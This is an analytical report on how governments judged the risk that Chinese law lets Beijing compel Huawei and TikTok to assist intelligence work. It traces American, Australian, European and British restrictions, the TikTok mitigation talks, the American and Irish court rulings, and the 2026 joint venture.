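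Critics of the American campaign pointed out these gaps at the time. *US likely exaggerated Huawei threat, security experts say*, an Associated Press story republished by The Christian Science Monitor, cited security experts who said that the case lacked specifics and that Chinese hackers did not need secret access to Huawei's routers because existing networks were so insecure. The Internet Governance Project's *Let's have an honest conversation about Huawei* (2019) found that none of the known Chinese cyber-espionage cases of the previous ten years had relied on the target's use of Huawei products. When it challenged the FCC in court that December, Huawei (2019) similarly argued that the regulator had not backed its findings with evidence.

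The most specific public allegation came two months later. According to *Huawei Can Covertly Access Telecom Networks, US Officials Say*, Slashdot's summary of a Wall Street Journal report, American officials said that Huawei could secretly enter mobile networks through access points designed for the police. They said intelligence showed that the company had had this ability for more than a decade. Huawei denied the allegation. Having the ability is not evidence that Huawei had used it or that Beijing had ordered it to.

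The United States had shared details of the intelligence with Britain and Germany in late 2019, so their governments could judge it better than the public could. Britain still decided in January 2020 to let Huawei supply less sensitive parts of its 5G network, with a limit on its market share. British officials may have believed the allegation and thought they could manage the risk, but they evidently did not find the intelligence damning enough to exclude Huawei altogether.

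Clarke gives a reason not to demand too much proof. He studied American court cases that depended on the quality of China's legal system and found that judges often held its critics to a very high standard of proof. He told the U.S.-China Perception Monitor that nobody can provide such specific information about an opaque system. The same difficulty applies to secret orders, which a company and its staff must hide.

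Silence about secret orders is stronger evidence that there were none if there might have been many than if there might have been only one. Suppose a customer thinks it equally likely that the state has given a company one secret order or none, and that an order has a one in ten chance of becoming public. If the customer hears of no order, their estimate that there was one should fall only from 50% to about 47%. Now suppose the customer thinks twenty orders and none are equally likely, and each order has a separate one in ten chance of exposure. All twenty would stay hidden only about 12% of the time, so silence should reduce the customer's estimate that there were twenty from 50% to about 11%.

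These numbers are invented, and real exposures would not be fully independent, since the same secrecy rules protect every order. But the example shows why both sides overstate their case. Years without a proven incident are fairly good evidence that Chinese companies have not handed over foreign customers' data on a large scale, because that would involve many employees, some of whom have left China and could talk. They are very weak evidence about whether a company has ever looked up a few activists for the Ministry of State Security.

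Chinese secrets sometimes leak. In February 2024, somebody published internal files from i-Soon, a Chinese contractor, showing that the police and state security agencies paid it to hack foreign governments and telecommunications companies. The files don't show whether the agencies also had help from companies like Huawei, which would be harder to discover.

Secrecy could explain why proof is missing, so a government that says "we would not expect to see evidence" has given a reason to keep its suspicion, but not to increase it. The case for discounting a Chinese company's promise to refuse the state therefore has to rest mainly on the state's power over companies and executives, for which there is good public evidence. There is little public evidence that the state has used this power to obtain foreign users' data from a Chinese company, and the best-documented incident took place at an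 American company.

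## How did governments use the argument against Huawei?

A US congressional committee argued in October 2012 that Chinese law would oblige Huawei and its rival ZTE to help the state, almost five years before the National Intelligence Law took effect. From 2018, Australia and several European countries used versions of this argument to restrict Huawei's role in 5G mobile networks. Most did not claim to have caught the company spying. Britain, which had inspected Huawei's products for years, found many flaws but did not blame them on the Chinese state.

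### The American case before Article 7

The US House intelligence committee investigated Huawei and ZTE for 11 months. Its report said that under Chinese law the two companies would be "obligated to cooperate with any request by the Chinese government" to use or access their systems for malicious purposes. A footnote cited Article 11 of the State Security Law of 1993, which let state security officers inspect any organisation's electronic communications equipment when state security required it.

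That article was weak support, because a power to inspect equipment does not let the state make a manufacturer alter what it sells abroad. Another article in the same law would have supported the committee's argument better, because it forbade organisations to refuse information to state security investigators. China replaced the law with the Counter-Espionage Law in 2014, so other governments later based the same argument on different statutes.

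The companies had proposed that outside experts test their products. The committee answered that finding every serious flaw in a complex product was a huge task, and that finding flaws hidden by a clever insider was nearly impossible. Huawei complained that the committee had "failed to provide clear information or evidence" for its concerns, according to Pinsent Masons' *Chinese telecoms firms pose national security risk, US intelligence committee claims*. This was a fair criticism of the public report, but the committee was mainly arguing about what China could make the companies do in future, and a lack of past incidents could not settle that.

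The committee could only make recommendations. In August 2018 Congress barred federal agencies from buying Huawei and ZTE equipment and, starting in 2020, from hiring contractors that used it. Huawei sued, arguing that Congress had punished it by name without a trial. A federal judge in Texas dismissed the case in February 2020, reasoning that doing business with the government is a privilege and not a right.

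The FCC meanwhile adopted its rule on federal subsidies over Huawei's objections. When it formally designated Huawei and ZTE as security threats in June 2020, its chairman, Ajit Pai, described them as "broadly subject to Chinese law obligating them to cooperate with the country's intelligence services". An appeals court upheld the rule a year later because it considered the FCC entitled to judge such risks. Neither court decided whether Huawei or its critics had read Chinese law correctly.

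### Australia's test of orders outside the courts

In August 2018 the Australian government told phone companies how to judge suppliers of 5G equipment. Its statement, published on the website of the communications minister, Mitch Fifield (2018), warned against vendors "likely to be subject to extrajudicial directions from a foreign government" that would conflict with Australian law. A phone company that used such a vendor might fail in its legal duty to protect its network. Huawei announced that the government had banned it and ZTE from supplying 5G technology. Engadget (2018), citing the *Financial Times*, reported that no other country had explicitly forbidden its phone companies to work with the two companies. The American ban then covered only government personnel, agencies and contractors.

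"Extrajudicial" means outside the courts, so the test is whether a foreign government could give a company orders without going through a court. This reasoning is close to Donald Clarke's argument that legal limits do not bind the party-state. The result does not depend on the wording of Article 7 or on whether the article covers a subsidiary in Sydney, so a legal opinion that read the Chinese statutes narrowly, like the one Huawei had commissioned, could not show that a vendor passed.

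Huawei had promised never to hand Australian customers' data to Chinese spy agencies, according to AOL's *Australia bans Huawei from 5G network over security concerns* (2018). TechCentral reported that the company had also held talks on meeting Australia's security requirements. Australian ministers answered that "no combination of technical security controls" reduced the risk enough.

This conclusion rested on a technical judgement about 5G. In older networks, the most sensitive functions, such as routing and billing, are in a "core" that the operator can separate from the "edge", the radios and other equipment that connect to customers' phones. In 5G, some sensitive functions move towards the edge, so a supplier excluded from the core might still be able to interfere with the whole network.

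The test is still in use. Guidance from Australia's Cyber and Infrastructure Security Centre (2025) does not list vendors or countries. It tells operators to consider whether a foreign government could give orders to anyone involved in a vendor's manufacturing, software development or support, and acknowledges that some exposure "may be unavoidable". Under this test, a European supplier with engineers in China could raise the same concern as Huawei, though to a lesser degree, because Beijing has no comparable power over its headquarters.

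*5G and National Security*, a paper from the Brussels think tank ECIPE, observed that this kind of screening assesses foreign governments and their control over vendors, not the vendors themselves. The observation is accurate, and such screening is hard on a well-behaved company, which cannot improve its result through its own conduct. But this does not refute the Australian reasoning, which applies even to an honest company.

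### The Czech warning and the Swedish licences

The Czech cyber agency, NÚKIB, issued a formal warning against Huawei and ZTE on 17 December 2018. Wccftech's *Czech Republic’s NCISA Issues Warning to Huawei and ZTE* quotes the agency's reasoning that China's legal and political environment "requires private companies to cooperate in meeting the interests of the PRC", including by taking part in intelligence work. The agency added that the companies "usually do not refrain from such cooperation". There is far less public evidence for this claim about how companies behave than for the claim about what the state can demand.

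NÚKIB's other reasons also concerned the Chinese state more than the two companies. It said China "actively pursues its interests" on Czech territory, according to Bloomberg Law's *Czech Cybersecurity Agency Warns of Huawei, ZTE Security Threat* (2018). A Czech intelligence report had recently warned of increased spying by Chinese diplomats, as Agence France-Presse reported in *Czech warning over Huawei, ZTE security 'threat'* (2018).

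The warning legally required 160 operators of critical infrastructure to begin analysing the risk, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Czech cyber intelligence agency warns of national security threat*. It was not a ban, and the argument about Chinese law had a modest role, as one threat for each operator to weigh against its own circumstances. NÚKIB took the same approach in 2025, when it issued a wider warning about any product that sends data to China or can be administered remotely from there. It rated the threat as "High", the third of four levels, and extended the warning to Hong Kong and Macau because of their close legal ties to the mainland.

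Sweden imposed a ban through its radio licences. Since January 2020, Swedish law has allowed the telecoms regulator, PTS, to grant a licence only if it can assume that the licensee's use of the frequencies will not harm national security. PTS consulted the security service and the armed forces before an auction of 5G frequencies. In October 2020 it barred the winners from using Huawei or ZTE products in central network functions and gave them until 1 January 2025 to remove any already installed. It reasoned that China's one-party state gives private companies "strong incentives" to act in line with the state's goals. A company can have such incentives even if it has received no order and could legally refuse one.

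Huawei challenged the conditions, and a Stockholm court briefly suspended them, which delayed the auction until January 2021. The court ruled for PTS in June 2021, giving great weight to the view of the security service and the armed forces because only they had a full picture of the threats to Sweden. An appeal court agreed a year later that PTS had good reason to think Huawei's products could harm national security. The rulings are good evidence that a European government could lawfully act on the argument, but weaker evidence that the argument is correct, since the judges relied heavily on the agencies whose assessment Huawei was disputing.

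### Britain inspects the code

Britain inspected Huawei's products because it did not want to exclude them or rely on the company's promises. The inspections took place at the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre, which opened in Banbury in 2010. Huawei paid for the centre and employed its staff, who held British security clearances. From 2014 a board led by a senior British intelligence official oversaw the work and published yearly reports.

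The reports were highly critical of Huawei's engineering. In the software for one base station, the inspectors found 70 full copies of four different versions of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. To fix a flaw in the library, engineers have to find and replace every affected copy, and they may well miss one. In March 2019 the board wrote that Huawei had made no material progress on problems raised the year before, and that it could offer "only limited assurance" about the long-term risks to British networks.

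The centre also had trouble confirming that the software running on Huawei's equipment came from the source code it had inspected. A computer converts source code into the program that the equipment runs, so the usual check is to repeat the conversion and compare the results. Huawei's process was so inconsistent that the centre could not do this reliably, and somebody could in theory have added a hidden function after the inspection. Outsiders who inspected an AI developer's code would face the same difficulty.

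The board reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre did not believe the flaws were "a result of Chinese state interference". This was good evidence in Huawei's favour because it came from intelligence officials who were openly critical of the company and had unusual access to its code. But the finding does not settle whether Beijing could use Huawei. A planted flaw can look like a careless one, and China's hackers could exploit careless ones anyway. Inspecting existing software also cannot reveal an order that the company has not yet received.

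British officials took the argument about Chinese law seriously. In January 2020 the National Cyber Security Centre advised that Huawei could, under the National Intelligence Law, "be ordered to act in a way that is harmful to the UK". On the same day the government let Huawei stay but barred it from the core of 5G networks and limited it to 35% of the edge. The government assumed that Huawei might receive such an order and tried to limit the damage the company could then do. Australia had rejected this approach because, unlike British officials, it thought that operators could not keep the core and edge of a 5G network apart.

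Six months later, Britain ordered phone companies to stop buying Huawei's 5G equipment by the end of 2020 and to remove what they had by the end of 2027. In May 2020, the United States had restricted Huawei's access to chips made with American technology. The National Cyber Security Centre concluded that Huawei would have to redesign its products around unfamiliar components, and that Britain could no longer be confident of managing the risk. Neither Chinese law nor Huawei's assurances had changed in those six months.

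This explanation fits the earlier findings, because inspectors who already struggled with Huawei's software would have struggled even more with redesigned equipment, but it was probably not the whole reason. In March, 38 Conservative members of parliament had voted against their own government on the issue. The American government had also been pressing Britain to exclude Huawei and using the argument about Chinese law to justify its campaign, so the argument may have influenced the British decision indirectly.

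### What Huawei and Beijing offered

Huawei's main offers went well beyond a denial:

- **Closing the company.** Ren Zhengfei's vow in January 2019 to shut Huawei down before harming its customers did not persuade the governments that went on to restrict it. They had no way to check it in advance or to enforce it later.
- **Agreements not to spy.** In May 2019 Huawei's chairman, Liang Hua, said in London that the company would sign "no-spy agreements" with governments, including Britain's. Such a contract could penalise a breach, but only after somebody had discovered it, and it would not cancel an order from Beijing. Britain continued to rely on inspection and on limits to Huawei's role.
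- **Access to source code.** Besides the British centre, Huawei opened sites in Bonn and Brussels where customers and governments could examine its products. Britain accepted this kind of access and learned a great deal from it. The American committee had already rejected testing as inadequate in 2012, and Australia's ministers thought that no technical controls would be enough.
- **Selling the technology.** In September 2019 Ren told *The Economist* that he would license Huawei's entire 5G technology, including its source code, to a Western company for a one-off fee. The buyer could change the code as it liked.

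Huawei's offer to sell the technology was its best answer to the argument, because a Western buyer could have rewritten the software and supplied its own updates. An order from the Chinese government to Huawei would then have had little effect on that buyer's customers. But the sale would not have reduced the risk from equipment that Huawei itself continued to sell, and no Western company accepted the offer.

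The Chinese government also gave assurances in early 2019. In February, Yang Jiechi, then China's most senior diplomat, told the Munich Security Conference that Chinese law does not require companies to install backdoors or collect intelligence. Premier Li Keqiang went further in March, telling reporters that asking companies to spy was not consistent with Chinese law and that China had not done so and would not in future.

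An assurance from Beijing could in principle be worth more than one from Huawei, because the state decides whether to give the order. Li's statement also covered the state's conduct, whereas Yang's covered only the law. But neither statement bound the intelligence agencies. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress can issue binding interpretations of Chinese laws, and could have ruled that Article 7 does not cover spying on foreign customers. Such a ruling would not have satisfied Clarke, but it would have given a company's lawyers something to show an intelligence officer, and breaking it would have harmed Beijing more than breaking a promise made at a press conference.

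### Germany moves from assurances to removal

Germany took longer than most of its allies to accept the argument. In December 2018, the month of the Czech warning, it declined to ban Huawei because it had no evidence that the company could use its equipment to spy for Beijing.

Germany at first combined testing with promises from suppliers. Briegleb's *Sicherheitskatalog* describes a 2020 draft of the network regulator's security rules, under which independent bodies would certify critical components and suppliers would have to be trustworthy. Briegleb's *5G* reports that the final 2021 rules required operators to obtain assurances from their suppliers. These assurances were a partial equivalent of the no-spying agreement that Huawei had offered.

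German officials later decided this was not enough. In July 2024 the interior minister, Nancy Faeser, announced an agreement with the country's three main operators. ABC News' *Germany to bar Chinese companies' components* reports that the operators must remove critical Huawei and ZTE components from the core of their 5G networks by the end of 2026, and replace the two companies' management systems in the rest of those networks by the end of 2029. Faeser cited the dangers of espionage and sabotage and the need to avoid one-sided dependencies. China's foreign ministry replied that there was "no evidence" that Chinese companies endangered any European country's security.

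The agreement largely spared base stations, the most numerous part of the network. In June 2026, a member of parliament said that nearly 60% of Deutsche Telekom's base stations used Chinese technology (Deutsche Welle, 2026). In November 2026, the German news agency dts (2026) reported in *5G* that the network regulator had drafted a list classing all functions of 5G base stations as critical, which would allow the interior ministry to ban Chinese base stations. The operators all called this disproportionate, and Deutsche Telekom warned that it would put service quality at risk. Huawei also objected. According to Yeni Şafak's *Germany to ban Chinese telecom gear from 5G networks*, a ban could in effect drive Huawei and ZTE out of the German market because manufacturers usually sell base stations as part of integrated systems.

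The legal test in Germany is whether a component is likely to harm public order or security, and the interior ministry may consider whether a foreign government directly or indirectly controls the manufacturer. Chancellor Friedrich Merz added a commercial argument in June, when he told parliament that China largely shuts European companies out of its own networks and that, if there were also security risks, Germany had no reason to let Chinese manufacturers in. Huawei could not remove the commercial objection by proving that it would never help China's intelligence services.

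### The European Union's proposed test

In January 2026 the European Commission's *The Cybersecurity Act 2* proposed making the argument part of EU law. Kurier's *EU droht Huawei und ZTE mit Verbot in kritischen Sektoren* reports that the EU had agreed on common 5G security measures in 2020, but that some countries had kept equipment from high-risk suppliers, partly because of the cost of replacing it. The proposed rules would be binding and cover 18 sectors, including electricity, water and medical devices.

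In the first of the proposal's two steps, the Commission would designate a country as a cybersecurity concern, mainly on non-technical grounds. According to the law firm CMS, these grounds include a country's laws or practices on early reporting of software flaws, a lack of legal remedies, and state support for hackers. Hogan Lovells, another law firm, adds the country's legal framework on access to data. The proposal named no country, but China's two-day rule for reporting software flaws and its Data Security Law fit these descriptions closely.

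Suppliers based in or controlled from the designated country would then generally count as high-risk. Mondaq's *EU Cybersecurity Act 2 Advances Amid Member States' Concerns Over EU Competence* explains that they would automatically lose access to EU funding, standard-setting and public contracts. Mobile operators would have 36 months to replace the suppliers' key components. The trade association BIIA notes that the draft gave suppliers a right of defence. A company could use this right to dispute who controlled it, but could hardly contest the content of its home country's laws.

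China objected strongly to the draft. *Overstretching cybersecurity risks is the EU’s great risk*, an editorial in the state-owned Global Times, argued that the draft broke the World Trade Organization's rules against discrimination and took over national security powers that belong to the member states. Several EU governments shared the concern about powers and asked the Council's lawyers to examine it. An adviser to the EU's Court of Justice had supported that concern in a separate case, finding that each state decides how to protect its own security.

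In late November 2026 the member states dropped the power to designate countries, partly for fear of Chinese retaliation. The Netherlands had commented that the EU should consider possible retaliation, according to the Greek business newspaper Oikonomikos Tachydromos (2026). Kitson (2026) reports in *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China* that regulators would still be able to ban individual suppliers' equipment or order its removal. Bart Groothuis, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, criticised the retreat and suggested that failing to name adversaries could weaken the EU's influence.

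The change to assessing individual companies may matter more to diplomats than to Huawei. The criteria meant for countries, including whether the state has access to data and whether the courts are independent, remain in the text and would now apply to companies, according to iDNES.cz's *Brusel couvá. Plošný zákaz čínských technologií neprojde, státy chtějí posuzovat jednotlivé firmy*. The article, which is critical of the original plan, points out that a company cannot change its country's legal order, so the EU could end up with a blacklist of companies chosen by the same criteria.

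According to the law firm ADCECIJA (2026), the draft describes a high-risk supplier as one susceptible to influence from a government outside the European Economic Area, in a way that could interrupt services, compromise data or affect the integrity of products. "Influence" is broader than the "directions" in Australia's test. It could cover a Party committee or a hint from a state shareholder, as well as an order, so a supplier would find it harder to prove that it was free of influence.

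None of this is law yet. The member states have also asked for more flexibility on the 36-month deadline, according to Telecompaper's *EU states call for flexible deadline to remove risky suppliers*. They hope to agree a common position by the end of 2026, and the European Parliament is due to vote in February 2027. Negotiations would follow with the Commission, which is expected to defend its original plan.

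## Why did TikTok's safeguards fail to satisfy governments?

In August 2022 TikTok offered the US government an agreement under which an American company would store American users' data and inspect the app's code, and the government could shut the service down if TikTok broke certain rules. Officials rejected the offer because ByteDance would still write the software and receive some of the data, and because they doubted they would notice a breach of the agreement. Congress then passed a law ordering ByteDance to sell TikTok, and two courts upheld it. In Europe, Ireland's privacy regulator fined TikTok €530 million, mostly because the company had not shown that European users' data was adequately protected when staff in China could access it.

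### What TikTok offered

ByteDance relaunched TikTok in the United States in 2018, after buying the video app Musical.ly. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of agencies that reviews foreign takeovers, began asking about the purchase a year later. In August 2020 it concluded that TikTok could not reduce the security risks enough, and President Trump ordered ByteDance to sell. TikTok sued, and the court paused the case in February 2021 so that the Biden administration could look for another solution.

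The two sides then negotiated a mitigation agreement, a contract in which a company accepts controls and outside monitoring so that a government will let it operate. TikTok counted at least 14 meetings or calls and submitted nine written presentations. The fullest public account of the final draft is in *TikTok Inc. and ByteDance Ltd. v. Merrick B. Garland* (2024), a ruling by the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

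Under the draft, a new subsidiary called TikTok U.S. Data Security (USDS) would control American users' data and the security of the American app. It would have a separate board, and the US government would approve its key managers. If an officer in Beijing ordered ByteDance to produce an American's messages, ByteDance would have to request them from people American officials had vetted.

The draft also sorted data into three tiers. "Protected Data" covered most personal information, including usernames, passwords and private content, and ByteDance could see it only under limited-access rules. ByteDance could receive the other two tiers. "Public Data" was whatever users had chosen to publish, and "Excepted Data" included encrypted phone numbers and email addresses, some technical fields, and anything users had agreed to share with TikTok's affiliates. The restrictions on Protected Data were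 meant to make compelled assistance nearly impossible by preventing staff in Beijing from opening files they might be ordered to hand over.

Oracle, an American software company, would store the data and inspect the source code, including the code that recommends videos. It would have 180 days for its first review. The inspection was meant to expose compelled assistance, because a hidden function that copied data or favoured certain videos would have to appear in the code. The American app would also run in Oracle's cloud, so Oracle was better placed than the inspectors of Huawei's equipment in Britain to check that the running software matched the code it had read.

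Finally, the government could order a temporary shutdown if TikTok ran unreviewed code or broke the rules on Protected Data. TikTok called this a "kill switch". It let a foreign government enforce the company's promise, which Ren Zhengfei's vow to close Huawei did not.

Without waiting for an agreement, TikTok began to carry out parts of the plan under the name Project Texas. It set up USDS and moved the American platform into Oracle's cloud.

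### Why American officials rejected it

The official who explained the decision to the court put TikTok's continuing ties to ByteDance first. Some American data would still go to China, and ByteDance executives would still direct TikTok's American business and remain in close contact with its managers.

TikTok's witnesses supported much of this. They described the American app as part of a single global platform and stated that ByteDance would "remain completely in control of developing the Source Code". An order from Beijing would therefore still reach the people who wrote the app, and American users would depend on Oracle to catch any resulting changes to the code. The government also said that ByteDance had earlier declined to stop sending American users' data to China to train the recommendation algorithm.

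After long discussions with Oracle's engineers, officials thought the company's code review was inadequate even with its large resources, partly because there was so much code. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who later examined the same evidence, wrote that the software's size and complexity might make violations impossible to detect.

Reading all the code would not have resolved officials' concerns either, because they thought Beijing could still use the platform's commercial features. TikTok's staff already promoted some videos and limited others for business reasons. If a manager promoted a video because Beijing wanted it seen, the code would look the same as when the manager promoted one to help an advertiser.

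The government also doubted that it could detect a breach, or trust the company to avoid one. It predicted that USDS's American employees "would not resist demands to comply" with ByteDance's instructions, even if they knew that Beijing was behind the instructions. Some evidence supported this prediction. Former employees had said that staff shared American users' data on internal systems that ByteDance's employees in China could open, and *Forbes* had reported that ByteDance employees misused American data even after TikTok created USDS. The court said that its decision did not depend on such press reports.

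The two sides disagreed most sharply over the shutdown power. TikTok said no earlier agreement of this type had given the government such a strong remedy. Officials replied that it did not let them close the platform based on their own assessment of the risk. They could use it only after specific breaches, which they would first have to discover.

The draft agreement would have made it much harder to move Americans' private data to China in bulk. The appeals court had "no doubt" that it would reduce the government's concerns to some extent. The agreement offered less protection against a small, targeted request, such as a single search for a dissident's contacts by someone with permission to see Protected Data. Oracle might have seen the search without seeing the order that prompted it.

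### The law of 2024

Congress responded with the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act. The House of Representatives passed it by 352 votes to 65 and the Senate by 79 to 18, and President Joe Biden signed it on 24 April 2024. The act banned companies (in practice, app stores and hosting services) from distributing, maintaining or updating TikTok in the United States from 19 January 2025.

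ByteDance could avoid the ban through a "qualified divestiture". The president had to determine that a foreign adversary no longer controlled the app and that the sale ruled out any "operational relationship" between the American business and its former affiliates under such control, including cooperation on the recommendation algorithm and agreements to share data. The draft agreement would have monitored ByteDance's connection with the American app, but the Act was meant to end it.

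TikTok argued that it could not separate the business within the 270 days allowed, and that China would block the export of the algorithm. The appeals court answered that if China did block the export, Beijing would be the source of TikTok's difficulty.

### The appeals court names two Chinese laws

The D.C. Circuit upheld the Act on 6 December 2024, citing two Chinese statutes as examples in its description of Chinese law. It correctly said that the National Security Law of 2015 requires citizens and companies to give necessary support to the security authorities. It also said that the Cybersecurity Law requires Chinese companies to grant the state "full access to their data". This overstates the law in the same way Christopher Wray did in 2019. Companies must help when asked, but they need not give the state standing access.

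The error probably made no difference to the result. The court could have cited the Data Security Law's duty to cooperate with demands for data. It also relied on government witnesses who said that companies based in China "do not operate with independence from the government", and that Beijing can reach an American subsidiary through its Chinese parent. This evidence, like Donald Clarke's argument about Huawei, concerns the state's power and does not depend on the wording of any statute.

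The government gave two reasons for the Act: it feared that China would collect Americans' data and that it would secretly manipulate what Americans saw on TikTok. The government had no specific intelligence that China had manipulated content in the United States, but it said ByteDance and TikTok had censored content outside China in response to Chinese demands. The judges found it "striking" that TikTok never squarely denied having manipulated content at Beijing's direction.

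TikTok argued mainly that the Act violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech, because the draft agreement would have met the government's concerns while restricting speech less. It wanted further hearings on disputed facts, such as whether anonymising data would work and how quickly Oracle could review the code. The court treated these as disagreements about how much risk was acceptable, and said the outcome would be the same even if TikTok were right about every fact. It thought judges should not replace the government's assessment of a security risk with their own.

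The ruling is poor evidence about whether the safeguards would have worked. The judges applied strict scrutiny, the most demanding test for a law that restricts speech, but gave great weight to the government's opinion where the answer depended on technical detail.

The judges identified a problem with the safeguards that was unrelated to China. Unlike a sale, the power to shut TikTok down would have involved the US government in the daily running of a major communications platform, which could itself have threatened free speech.

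Chief Judge Sri Srinivasan agreed with the result but preferred a less demanding test. He pointed out that the United States had restricted foreign ownership of radio stations since 1912, and that the Navy had supported tighter limits in 1934 because it feared espionage and propaganda. This history makes the Act look less like a special measure against China, though none of the earlier laws named a specific company.

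### The Supreme Court relies on a House report

The US Supreme Court heard *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* on 10 January 2025 and upheld the Act without dissent a week later, two days before the ban was due to begin. The Court relied only on the government's concern about data and left open whether the fear of manipulated content would have been enough.

Without naming a Chinese statute, the court wrote that Chinese laws require ByteDance to "assist or cooperate" with the government's "intelligence work", and to ensure that the government has "the power to access and control private data" the company holds. It took these phrases from a House of Representatives committee report, and also cited several pages of the government's evidence. The first description is close to Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law, but the second has the same fault as the appeals court's account of the Cybersecurity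 Law.

The committee had written its report to recommend the bill, so the court took its account of Chinese law largely from the legislature whose law it was reviewing. The court did not discuss lawyers' disagreement over Article 7 or whether the duty extends to a company's foreign subsidiaries. The ruling established that Congress could act on this reading of Chinese law, but it is not independent evidence that the reading is right.

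TikTok did not seriously dispute how much data it collected or how China could use it. It argued that Beijing was unlikely to compel it to hand over data because China had more effective ways to get the same information. This was a serious point, since Chinese hackers had already taken personal records from the US government, a credit agency and a health insurer. But the justices did not have to decide how likely such an order was, because they gave "substantial deference" to Congress's predictions and asked only whether Congress had drawn a reasonable inference from substantial evidence. The government therefore did not have to show that China had ever used ByteDance to get TikTok's data.

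TikTok also objected that the Act ignored other apps that collect as much data. The court answered that Congress did not have to address the whole problem at once, and that TikTok's size and its exposure to Chinese control justified different treatment. It also said the government could choose its own solution over the draft agreement and other alternatives, as long as that solution was not much broader than necessary. The justices stressed that their ruling was narrow and that a law aimed at any other company would need a separate analysis.

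Two justices wrote separately. Sonia Sotomayor objected that the court had assumed that the Act affected free speech, when earlier cases left no doubt that it did. Gorsuch had "serious reservations" about the test his colleagues had applied. He was glad that they had not endorsed the argument about content manipulation, which he thought hard to distinguish from an editor's ordinary choices. He also welcomed their decision not to consider the government's classified evidence, which TikTok's lawyers could not see. The appeals court had not relied on that evidence either.

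Gorsuch discussed in more detail than the main opinion why the alternatives might fail. Congress could have made it a crime for TikTok's American staff to send data abroad, but the evidence suggested that Chinese agents would not fear American penalties. Enforcing such a rule might also have required the government to monitor Americans' data itself. He accepted that the danger was real but did not know whether the Act would work, because China might replace the lost source of data with another.

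### Ireland puts the burden on TikTok

Under EU privacy law, a company that transfers personal data outside Europe must itself make sure that the data keeps a level of protection "essentially equivalent" to the EU's. A regulator can therefore act without showing that a foreign government is likely to demand the data. TikTok has its main European establishment in Ireland, so the Irish regulator led the case.

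According to its summary of the decision, the Data Protection Commission (2025) examined transfers between July 2020 and May 2023. TikTok kept European users' data in Singapore and the United States, but employees in China could open it remotely, which counted as a transfer to China under EU law. In its own legal assessment, TikTok accepted that parts of Chinese law fell short of European standards. The assessment covered several laws, including the National Intelligence Law, the Cybersecurity Law, and China's laws on terrorism and espionage.

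TikTok argued that Chinese authorities cannot lawfully compel anyone to provide data stored outside China, so these laws did not matter. The regulator replied that remote access from China still meant processing the data on computers there. When an engineer in Beijing opens a file stored in Singapore, its contents reach a computer in Beijing.

The regulator found that TikTok had not assessed Chinese law and practice well enough to know whether its safeguards worked. It did not find that Chinese officials had obtained anyone's data, or rule on what Chinese law allows them to demand. On 30 April 2025 it fined TikTok €485 million for transferring data to China and €45 million for a privacy policy that had not named China as a destination. It also ordered the company to suspend the transfers.

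TikTok had told the regulator throughout the inquiry that it did not store European users' data on servers in China. In April 2025 it admitted that this was wrong, according to the Data Protection Commission (2025). TikTok had discovered in February that some of the data had been on Chinese servers, and said it had since deleted that data. The regulator opened a second inquiry in July.

Nobody has suggested that Beijing ordered this, and TikTok found and reported the error itself, which counts somewhat in its favour. But a false statement about where data is stored can go uncorrected for years when outsiders have to rely on the company's word, even if there is no secret order to hide.

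TikTok's answer in Europe is Project Clover, announced in 2023. The programme stores European users' data in dedicated data centres and replaces identifying details with codes before some staff see the data. NCC Group, a British security company, monitors access. The regulator considered these changes but still decided to suspend the transfers.

TikTok appealed to Ireland's High Court, which put the suspension on hold in November 2025. The judge, Rory Mulcahy, found the evidence of TikTok's losses "robust" and the possible harm to users' rights "far from certain" (Irish Legal News, *High Court*). The regulator challenged the delay, but the Supreme Court later found for TikTok (Irish Examiner, *Supreme Court finds for TikTok in its dispute*). At the full hearing in March 2026, TikTok's barrister called the regulator's concerns about Chinese law "misplaced" (The Irish Times, *TikTok challenge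 to DPC privacy breach finding opens before High Court*, 2026).

In June 2026 the High Court upheld the finding that TikTok had broken the law. Mondaq's *Verify, Guarantee, Demonstrate*, a briefing by lawyers, explains that the regulator only had to identify a gap in TikTok's own assessment, not study Chinese law independently. A company from a country with vague security laws will find this standard hard to meet, because it has to produce convincing evidence about how its own government behaves in secret.

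However, the regulator had erred by refusing to consider a third expert opinion on Chinese law from TikTok and by dismissing Project Clover without explanation. The court cancelled the order to suspend the transfers and told the regulator to reconsider. European data can continue to go to China in the meantime (Newman, 2026, *Irish court upholds TikTok GDPR findings, orders review of data transfer measures*).

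The court upheld the regulator's power to fine TikTok but left the amount for a further judgment, according to McCann FitzGerald's *DPC Annual Report 2025*. It ruled separately on the fines on 30 June. *Irish court tells regulator to reconsider TikTok’s China data-transfer ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported the same day that the court had upheld the €530 million fine. By then the regulator was considering new sanctions, and TikTok repeated that it had never received a data request from the Chinese authorities (The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission reconsidering TikTok data-transfer ban after court ruling* (2026)). In its new decision, the regulator will have to explain whether Project Clover protects users from Chinese law, a question that neither its first decision nor the court has answered.

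### The American joint venture

TikTok briefly went offline in the United States in January 2025, and Trump then repeatedly delayed enforcement of the ban. On 22 January 2026, a new company, TikTok USDS Joint Venture, took over the American app. Oracle, Silver Lake (an American investment firm) and MGX (an Abu Dhabi investor) each hold 15%, according to PetaPixel's *TikTok Secures Its US Future by Creating New Joint Venture* (2026). Other investors, including the family office of the computer maker Michael Dell, bring the non-ByteDance share to 80.1%.

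ByteDance keeps a 19.9% stake, just below the Act's limit. The Act treats a company as controlled by a foreign adversary if people or companies based in that country own at least 20%.

Most of the venture's seven directors are American. One who is not, Shou Zi Chew, still runs TikTok in the rest of the world, according to BGR's *TikTok In America Is Now US-Owned With Major Changes Coming* (2026). Like the state's director at ByteDance's Chinese subsidiary, he cannot outvote the other directors but would normally see the board's papers.

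Many of the safeguards come from the 2022 draft. Oracle stores American users' data and reviews the source code, outside experts audit the security programme, and the venture decides what content to remove. The main change is that ByteDance can no longer give the American company orders as its parent, which was the easiest way for a demand from Beijing to reach American data.

ByteDance still owns the recommendation algorithm and licenses it to the venture, which will retrain it on American users' data in Oracle's cloud. PetaPixel points out that this may conflict with the Act's ban on cooperation over the algorithm. Under the Act, the president decides whether a sale qualifies, and Trump had already approved the plan in a September 2025 order.

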